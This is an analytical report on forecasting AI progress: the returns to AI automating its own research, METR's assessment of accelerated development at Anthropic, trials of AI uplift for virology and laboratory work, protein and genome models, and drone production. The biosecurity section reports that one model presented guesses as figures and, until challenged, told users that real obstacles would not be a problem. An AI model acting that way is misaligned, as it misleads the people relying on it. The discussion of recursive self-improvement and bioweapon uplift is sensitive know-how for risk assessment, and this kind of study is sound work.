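At first, a forecast's error grows more slowly than the number of years it looks ahead. Once the forecast looks further ahead than the record goes back, uncertainty about the rate of improvement causes most of the error, which then grows almost in proportion to the number of years ahead. Farmer and Lafond found that the formula described the hindcast errors well when it allowed for correlated shocks in successive years, even though the technologies improved at very different rates.

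Extending the pace since 2024 uses the more relevant data if AI development changed that year, but a forecast for 2032 from such a short record will have a much larger error than one from a long record. Using the data since 2019 reduces the random error but risks averaging two different rates.

When a trend is steep, an error in the predicted level causes a smaller error in the predicted date. If the horizon doubles every four months, a forecast that is wrong about the level by a factor of eight is wrong about the date by only a year. If the horizon doubles every year, the same forecast is wrong about the date by three years.

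Farmer and Lafond studied costs, which people can measure in dollars, and their formula assumes that the underlying rate stays the same. The formula doesn't account for the chance that a technology reaches its limit, that funding for the next technology runs out, or that AI starts to speed up its own development. The errors in the table are therefore closer to a minimum for AI forecasts.

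## Whether AI that speeds up AI research changes the returns

Farmer and Lafond studied technologies that people improved, such as solar panels, which got cheaper over the years but couldn't help with research on the next generation. AI models already write code and run experiments for the companies that build them. If each model does enough of the work of producing the next, ability could rise faster than its past relationship with compute suggests. Aschenbrenner's route to superintelligence and the later dates in *AI 2027* both depend on this feedback.

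### The returns parameter

Software efficiency doubles when the same result takes half the compute. If AI does the research, a doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles the research effort. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next doubling takes more effort than the last.

Which effect wins depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *S* is software efficiency and *E* is all the research effort so far, and both start at 1, then

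*S* = *E*^*r*

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, so effort per month is proportional to *S*. To double *S*, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), but after each doubling the AI researchers work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes six.

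| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fifth | Infinitely many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 1.4 | 6 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 33 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Never |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 12 | Never |
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 96 | Never |

Above one, progress accelerates. Below one, it fades. Nothing can double infinitely many times in 20 months, so if *r* starts above one it must eventually fall, and the formula gives no clue as to when. (The accelerating curve in the *AI 2027* timeline model has the same shape as this formula with *r* at about 1.18.)

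Automating research can still be important and harmful when *r* is below one. If handing research to AI makes it ten times faster at first, progress then slows from that higher speed, but it may stay faster than it was before automation for years.

### Estimates from image recognition and chess

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from the record of past research that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The relevant estimates of *r* come from work at Epoch AI on fields where research effort can be compared with gains in efficiency. They are about 1.4 for image recognition and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Both estimates are very uncertain, and they fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

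A bigger problem is that the researchers behind these gains also had more and more compute for experiments. Suppose labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that doubling both doubles research effort but doubling labour alone raises it by only about 40%. If the measured *r* of 1.4 reflects growth in both, the effective *r* is half that, or 0.7, once the supply of chips stops growing. Because this is below one, the feedback then fades.

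Eth and Davidson consider this bottleneck, along with the months it takes to train a model from scratch. In the table's top row, the fifth doubling takes only six weeks, which leaves no time for a long training run. They answer that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can run more experiments and finish training sooner. Their answer holds if small experiments are informative. But the number of useful experiments hardly rises if researchers can learn what they need only from experiments at the scale of the leading models, and developers respond to every efficiency gain by training bigger models. Gundlach and colleagues found that most algorithmic gains appear only at larger scale, which is a reason to worry about this.

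### Thorstad's case, and ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the idea that self-improving machines will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they exceed people by orders of magnitude. He mainly disputes the assumption about growth, arguing that sustained acceleration would be extraordinary and that its defenders have offered far too little evidence for it. He also gives reasons to expect that growth will not keep accelerating: good ideas get harder to find, a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part, physical resources run short, and exponential growth in computing power has tended to bring only linear gains in what computers achieve.

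The standard evidence on whether new ideas take more research effort over time comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. Across the American economy, research effort has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, but productivity has not grown any faster.

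Thorstad is right that this is the normal pattern. But *r* already allows for it, and the outcome depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find compared with how much they achieve. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers doubled about four times. When both grow at steady rates, cumulative effort doubles as often as yearly effort, so *r* for chips was about five. The same calculation for the whole economy gives less than a half. So *r* was far above one even in the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, although some of the progress came from chip makers' increasingly expensive equipment. Chip progress didn't keep accelerating itself because better chips didn't increase the number of chip designers.

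His point about linear gains repeats the per-tenfold claim, and it does make the expected gains smaller. By the earlier estimate, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 14 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so one doubling of software efficiency adds only about four. But the gains are linear over time only if the doublings come at a steady pace, and they accelerate if the doublings get faster. In the row where *r* is 1.4, software alone adds about 8 points a year during the first doubling and 19 a year during the fifth.

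The demand for evidence is harder to answer, at least for the strong claim he attacks, because nobody has shown that *r* would stay above one long enough to produce intelligence orders of magnitude beyond ours. Many arguments about risk require much less, since developers and governments would already have little time to react if a few years of progress happened in one.

### What the slow half allows

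Thorstad's point about bottlenecks has a simple formula, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest doesn't change, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five spent writing code and five waiting for experiments. If AI writes the code ten times faster, the project takes 5.5 weeks. Even if AI writes the code instantly, the project still takes five weeks, so speeding up the coding alone can at most double the project's speed.

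| Share of the work sped up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | No limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2× |
| 80% | 1.7× | 3.6× | 5× |
| 90% | 1.8× | 5.3× | 10× |
| 95% | 1.9× | 6.9× | 20× |

Once AI is very fast at the research tasks it can do, making it even faster at them achieves little, and progress depends on extending it to the remaining tasks. Raising the share of the work AI can do from 90% to 95% doubles the maximum overall speedup.

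The formula also affects how to read companies' reports of sharp increases in code output. A post by Kwa, a METR researcher, considers the case where the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck. A commenter on the post explains that, in this case, if researchers used to spend half their time on that other work, faster coding can at most double their code output. If output rises by much more, either the other work has sped up too or the bottleneck wasn't strict. For instance, people may be testing ideas that weren't worth coding before and finding good ones about as often, in which case the amount of code overstates the progress.

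The formula assumes a fixed list of tasks, which may make it too pessimistic. A team that can produce code easily but finds experiments expensive can redesign its work, for example by analysing each experiment more thoroughly so that it needs fewer.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until recently, there was little evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research. METR had found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers about 20% slower in early 2025. It started a new experiment that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as unreliable. More and more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it had trouble timing people who ran several AI agents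 at once.

Much better evidence came on 5 November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included around 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

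METR relied publicly on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), up from 15–16 points a year to about 29. From all its evidence, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

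Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes new, unreleased models. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old pace, could explain the released models, but that explanation no longer fits once the unreleased models are included.

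The estimate still depends on the method. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis choices, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A jump of this size has also happened before for a different reason. Epoch AI found that growth in its index sped up by 90% around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning arrived. So a near-doubling of the pace isn't enough to show that AI is doing the research.

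### What caused the doubling

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute kept growing, but its growth did not speed up enough to explain the change, so the company is getting more ability from each tenfold increase in compute than it used to. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that these can't explain why it has lasted.

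METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration and that other causes played a large part in late 2025, but it calls this judgement very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. AI mostly helps by assisting human researchers. It can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might.

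In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. The finding also covers only a year, while most arguments about compute and data limits concern the end of the decade.

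Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and the analysis of several bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that details of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR's own staff disagreed about how to interpret the data.

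METR also disclosed that, halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. In addition, METR disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of its team, who declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

METR also lists reasons the main estimate could be wrong. It may be too high because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates have recently risen further, or because the index has at times understated the growth in real-world effects. At present I see no way to work out the net effect of these errors from outside the company.

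Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that Anthropic based this declaration on what it expects from future models, and that a day earlier it had said its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

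### From double the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra, whose Bio Anchors report greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a doubling of overall progress implies that researchers have sped up by far more.

If compute and algorithms each used to supply half of the growth in effective compute, doubling that growth while compute grows as before requires algorithms to improve three times as fast, raising their contribution from 0.5 to 1.5 of the original total. Cotra uses a range of two to three. She then assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important for finding better algorithms, so labour must speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner,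 so holding the new pace takes more and more labour. Her rough estimate for the present is a tenfold speed-up of labour.

She notes that this is close to the twelvefold figure from the staff polls, but the polls are so weak that the match is poor support for her result. The result also depends heavily on how important labour is. If labour counted for two thirds of research effort instead of half, a threefold speed-up in algorithms would need only about five times the labour at the start.

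Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds again depends on who is right about bottlenecks. Suppose a ninefold speed-up of labour has doubled overall progress, and better AI then raises the speed-up to 36-fold. In Cotra's model, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, progress rises to 3.5 times the old pace. If the remaining work is a strict bottleneck, Amdahl's formula gives 2.2 times, and no amount of extra labour can raise it above 2.3. Both models fit the initial doubling equally well, so the doubling can't show which is right.

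In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) revisits his earlier work with Eth in light of the assessment. He now thinks that a given improvement in models adds much more research labour than he had expected, but he has changed his mind only slightly about whether labour can make up for a lack of compute. METR's results are evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth also accelerates, but not against the view he finds more plausible, that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. He considers accelerating progress more likely than before and says it "could still go either way". Even without it, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress much faster than it is now.

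## The virus example: from test scores to laboratory results

Faster AI research would produce models that know more biology sooner. Whether that knowledge would lead to a dangerous virus is a separate question that the argument from scale usually leaves out, as *AI 2027* does with its fictional Agent-1. Since 2025, researchers have directly tested whether such knowledge leads to practical results, and their findings differ greatly between computer work and laboratory work.

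### Models against virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, measures practical knowledge. According to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped create it, the test has 322 questions, some with images, that focus on what to do when a laboratory experiment goes wrong. The test leaves out overtly hazardous material.

Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, better than 94% of the experts (METR, 2026). A year later, GPT-5.5 scored 52% when SecureBio tested it before its release. It beat every expert who had taken the test, as Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done.

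The highest recent scores are a little under 60%. Anthropic describes each new model's abilities and risks in a system card released with the model. The September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives 58% for that model, 59% for the earlier Mythos 5 and 55% for Opus 5. Gaps this small mean little, since Opus 5 was three points ahead of Mythos 5 instead of four behind when Anthropic ran the test with older software. Models also outscore experts on a companion test about pathogens of particular concern. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores between 48% and 61% for 13 models, compared with 31% for experts.

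The models are clearly better than the virologists at this test, but the scoring rule exaggerates the difference. The 58% is 2.6 times the virologists' average of 22%. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the correct ones and no others. If there are five statements and each judgement is independent, getting 22% of questions right takes 74% accuracy per statement, and getting 58% right takes 90%.

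### A milestone expected after 2030

In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. Most expected it after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that o3 had matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

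Caution about extrapolation made these forecasts at least five years too late. But the milestone came so soon after the survey that the experts probably misjudged the models available at the time more than they misjudged the trend. Someone who underestimates current models will get the dates wrong even with a perfect formula for future progress.

The institute also asked the experts how such milestones would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the VCT and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus. It is odd that the second increase is smaller, because non-experts making a virus would be much more direct evidence of danger than a test score. The experts evidently took the test seriously, but I would not treat 1.5% as a precise estimate of the risk.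 They also thought that safeguards could undo most of the increase. The median fell from 1.25% to 0.4% with better protection against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the practical question in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of them work at Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

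Participants worked alone on five tasks that together serve as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. They received objectives but no instructions. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

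The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Forecasters had also expected more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the result. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, so the trial contradicts the 27% forecast. The trial is compatible with the expectation that AI would roughly double the success rate, since the forecast ratio of 2.25 is inside the trial's interval. The virologists' forecasts, 30% and 40%, were the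 least accurate, mainly because they expected too much of beginners with only the internet.

Some of the other results favour AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in success rates was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

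An earlier pilot at Los Alamos, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also found a slight benefit for beginners, but it had only ten participants, so the difference could easily have been due to chance.

### Beginners at a computer

Beginners gain far more from AI when the task is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports on 57 novices who worked through eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, including the VCT. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI were much more likely to write a workable protocol, or set of laboratory instructions, for a virology procedure.

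| Task | Participants | Effect of AI, compared with internet alone | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completing all three core laboratory tasks | 153 novices | 0.79 times the success rate | 0.24–2.62 |
| A typical laboratory task, pooled estimate | The same 153 | 1.42 times the success rate | 0.74–2.62 |
| Biology questions and computer tasks | 57 novices | 4.16 times the accuracy | 2.63–6.87 |
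| Writing a workable protocol | Non-experts | 4.7 times the odds | 2.8–7.9 |

The last row gives a ratio of odds, which is larger than the ratio of probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had written a workable protocol, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 54% of the AI group had, or 2.7 times the share. The intervals are still clearly above one in the lower two rows, but not in the upper two.

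### Why the two kinds of result diverged

The bottleneck formula from the discussion of AI research partly explains this. AI helped most with growing cells, a task that more than half the internet group completed without AI. If everyone in that group had succeeded at growing cells and the other two tasks had stayed as hard, the share completing all three would have risen only from 6.6% to about 12%.

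AI helped less with assembling DNA, where the models had to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials, and often made mistakes. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but their requests were no more often correct. An expert might have noticed the mistakes. Experts write the questions in tests like the VCT, using the right technical terms and including the relevant details. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter, and so may never ask the model the question that it can answer correctly when an expert writes it.

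Some laboratory skills are also hard to learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

Better use of the models might have closed some of the gap. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. On the computer tasks, novices with AI did worse than the models alone, so they weren't getting everything they could from the models. But participants in the laboratory trial who used AI more did no better, at least at growing cells. The UK AI Security Institute reports that novices in its own laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with a model, but it gives no figures. Neither pattern is good evidence about whether using AI more helps,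 since people who are struggling may ask for more help, and motivated people may both ask more and work harder.

### Trials with trained biologists

System cards report trials of people with more training, but these mostly test the plans they write. In a 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with PhD-level training planned how to reconstruct a virus, and they scored about twice as high with the model as with the internet alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports further trials with 33 such biologists. In the virology trial, scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the model working as an agent. Participants assisted by Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, and those assisted by Opus 4.6 made 6.6. Graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

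A plan for a long procedure works only if it has no critical errors, so even a seemingly modest drop from 6.6 errors per plan to 4.3 can matter a lot. If critical errors occur independently and at random, the share of plans without any rises from 0.14% to 1.4%. At an average of one error per plan, it would be 37%. Workable plans could therefore appear quite suddenly, like the fully correct answers in the ten-token example.

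For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied on expert judgement. Biologists who tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model rated its usefulness at a median of 2 out of 4, which means it saved an expert meaningful time. In a separate exercise, five biologists, each working with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher than the generalists, but graders couldn't reliably tell which group had written a plan. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

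The experts also found serious weaknesses. The model rarely produced new ideas and kept proposing the same design. It made order-of-magnitude errors, presented guesses as figures and, until challenged, told users that real obstacles wouldn't be a problem. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of the errors.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the world-leading specialists that a team would need to develop a new biological weapon. As a precaution, though, it treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training produce a known one. MCNAIR reviewed the first conclusion and objects that it may depend on fewer than ten experts. The chemistry ratings show why the small number matters, since two of the three chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a zero.

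Outside testers at SecureBio reached a similar view of a rival model. In the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio's biologists report that the model gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, although the work still needed human input.

### Larger protein models that predict worse

The models described so far learned mostly from text. Specialised biological models learn from protein or DNA sequences, and some have stopped improving with size.

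A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds. A protein language model learns to predict missing amino acids from the rest of the chain. Researchers use it for fitness prediction, which means estimating how well a protein will work after a mutation. They compare the probability the model gives the mutated sequence with the probability it gives the natural one. Evolution tends to remove harmful mutations, so a mutation is likely to be harmful if a model trained on natural proteins gives it a low probability.

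ProteinGym, a public benchmark, checks such predictions against measurements from more than 200 laboratory experiments. In a 2025 analysis, *Have We Hit the Scaling Wall for Protein Language Models?*, Pascal Notin, one of its creators, found that performance in several families of models levelled off at about 1 billion parameters and declined beyond about 5 billion. Simple methods that used the protein's three-dimensional structure and related proteins in other species did better than models with billions of parameters.

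Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*. Larger models tend to give natural sequences higher probabilities, which helps only up to a point. Suppose a model gives the natural amino acid at some position a probability of 60%, a chemically similar one 20% and a very different one almost nothing. Those probabilities rank the possible mutations sensibly. A larger model that has nearly memorised the protein may give the natural amino acid 99.9%. The other 19 then share the remaining 0.1%, so they all look almost equally bad, and their ranking is a poor guide to which mutations a real protein would tolerate.

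This is a worse problem than diminishing returns. The larger model is better at predicting sequences, which it was trained to do, but worse at predicting fitness, which is what its users care about. Anyone who extrapolated from the falling loss would wrongly expect fitness prediction to improve.

More data still seems to help. *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* compares models trained on yearly snapshots of a protein database from 2011 to 2024. Predictions of protein function improved as the database grew, though not every year, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off.

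General-purpose models may also get around the limit. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 1,000 unpublished variants of the outer shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy and asked which would assemble correctly. Using only its knowledge and reasoning, the model did better than a simple application of ESM-2, a widely used protein language model. Many methods beat plain protein language models on ProteinGym, so this is a fairly low bar. But the result still means a plateau in one kind of biological model is poor evidence that AI in general will stop improving at the same task.

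### Working viruses from genome models

Genome language models learn from DNA instead of proteins. In September 2025, King and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using two of them, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses.

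This was the first time AI had designed whole genomes that worked, and it is the best evidence that biological design by AI can succeed outside a computer. It provides little evidence about the effect of model size, because the study didn't compare larger and smaller models. The Evo models also rank near the bottom of ProteinGym, so a poor benchmark score didn't rule out a striking practical result.

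Data and human selection clearly mattered. The researchers started with a small and very well-studied virus. They chose which of the models' many outputs to test, and about 95% of the ones they tested failed. Evo's developers had deliberately left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data.

Going from this result to a pandemic virus would require much more than a larger model. A laboratory can quickly see whether a bacteriophage kills bacteria, and can discard the failures with little effort. It can't measure how a new virus would spread among people that way, so the step that picked out the 16 successes has no easy equivalent.

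### How sceptics and worried researchers read the evidence

Sceptics can point mainly to the largest trial in a real laboratory, which found no significant benefit. When Parry and colleagues told their panel the result, many forecasters moved towards the sceptics' view, and the median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The panel had given the 0.3% estimate after o3 matched the top virologists on the test. The earlier experts had put the risk at 0.3% without that milestone and 1.5% with it. The two panels had different members and slightly different questions, but the comparison suggests that passing the test alarmed people less than the earlier experts had predicted.

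*Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an essay by an anonymous biologist, accuses the company of making strong claims about biological risk while offering poor public evidence that its models are competent at biology. It also warns that safety filters as strict as those on Claude Fable 5 at its release would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The complaint about evidence has some merit, since Anthropic's case depends heavily on written plans and experts' ratings. The complaint about filters is about the drawbacks of precautions, not how dangerous the models are.

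Worried researchers reply that the trial tested beginners with the models of mid-2025. Anthropic has since concluded that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning abilities they couldn't find elsewhere. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, adds that people may take months to learn to use a model well, and other companies may take months to build useful tools on top of it. An eight-week trial would miss both. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues themselves warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

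Much of the disagreement is about whose abilities matter. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They would also be more likely to have the hand skills that the novices in the laboratory trial lacked. The trial gives little information about such people, and METR notes that trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run.

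While models knew less than virologists, companies could use low test scores to help rule out serious danger. The scores are now high, which removes that reassurance but doesn't establish that the danger is real. METR's author therefore wants laboratory trials about every six months, and argues that developers should have safeguards ready before a trial shows an urgent need for them. The first trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for creating the VCT.

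After learning the 2025 result, the median forecaster on Parry and colleagues' panel expected 7% of an AI-assisted group to complete the core tasks in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If a repeat instead found that 25% completed them with AI and 5% without, the panel's median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%.

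## The drone example: from software ability to factory output

Someone who wanted to cause an epidemic would need to make very little of a virus, because it copies itself. Drones have to be manufactured, so a prediction that AI will produce them in overwhelming numbers is a claim about parts, factories and raw materials. A model's skill at writing software that steers a drone is poor evidence for that claim.

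### What the factories make now

Most drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target while watching live video. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, faced scepticism when he first promised 1 million drones a year. In July 2026 he said Ukraine was making 10 million a year and could double that with foreign support, as Struck-Feshchenko reports in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026).

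Outside estimates are lower. TechRadar's *'More than any other country in the world'* gives about 4 million for 2025, including naval drones, and 5 to 6 million for 2026. In UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), a serving soldier and former member of parliament expects 8 to 9 million FPV drones alone. Some of the gap may come from confusing output with capacity, which Ukraine's security council puts at more than 8 million FPV drones a year across more than 160 companies. The choice of figure greatly changes the trend. Growth from 4 million to 5.5 million in a year implies that output doubles every 26 months, while growth to 10 million implies that it doubles every nine months.

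Russia's figures are just as uncertain. *Russian aircraft production surges as Putin pivots to drone war* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, states that Russia made 1.4 million drones in 2024. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Aircraft Output More Than Doubles as Drone Production Surges* (2026) describes that figure as only the plan. Vladimir Putin later said that Russian troops had received over 1.5 million drones that year (Digi24, *15.000 de drone pe zi*). In June 2026 a deputy prime minister told a newspaper that Russian companies could supply more than 15,000 FPV drones a day, as many as they had made in a month in 2023 (TASS, *FPV drone production capacity in Russia exceeds 15,000 units per day*). If he is right, the rate rose about 30-fold in three years, doubling roughly every seven months.

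China makes most of the world's civilian drones. Its exports rose from 3.27 million in 2022 to 4.95 million in 2025, or about 15% a year, according to Choi's *Civilian Drones, 80% of the World* (2026, in Korean). CFi.CN's *China's drone exports grow 17.8%* (2026, in Chinese) puts exports for the first eight months of 2026 at 3.32 million, up 18.8%. TechRadar's estimate that China makes 2 million drones a year must therefore be too low. Demand at home is growing faster than exports. China had 3.29 million registered drones at the end of 2025, 51% more than a year earlier, and they flew 70% more hours, according to Xinhua's *China's registered UAVs jump 51 pct in 2025* (2026).

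| Country and measure | Before 2025 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine, all drones | No figure | About 4 million | 5–6 million (outside estimate) or 10 million a year (Zelensky) |
| Russia | 1.4 million planned for 2024, all types | No figure | Capacity of about 5.5 million a year, FPV only |
| China, exports only | 3.27 million in 2022 | 4.95 million | 3.32 million by August |
| United States, one military programme | No figure | No figure | 13,440 by late August |

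The American row comes from the Drone Dominance Program, in which companies compete for orders of FPV drones. The eleven winners of the first contest were supposed to deliver all their drones within four and a half months. After more than five months, they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on the programme's tracker, and only three had finished (Roblin, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, 2026). The Pentagon still planned to buy about 60,000 more after the second contest, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026).

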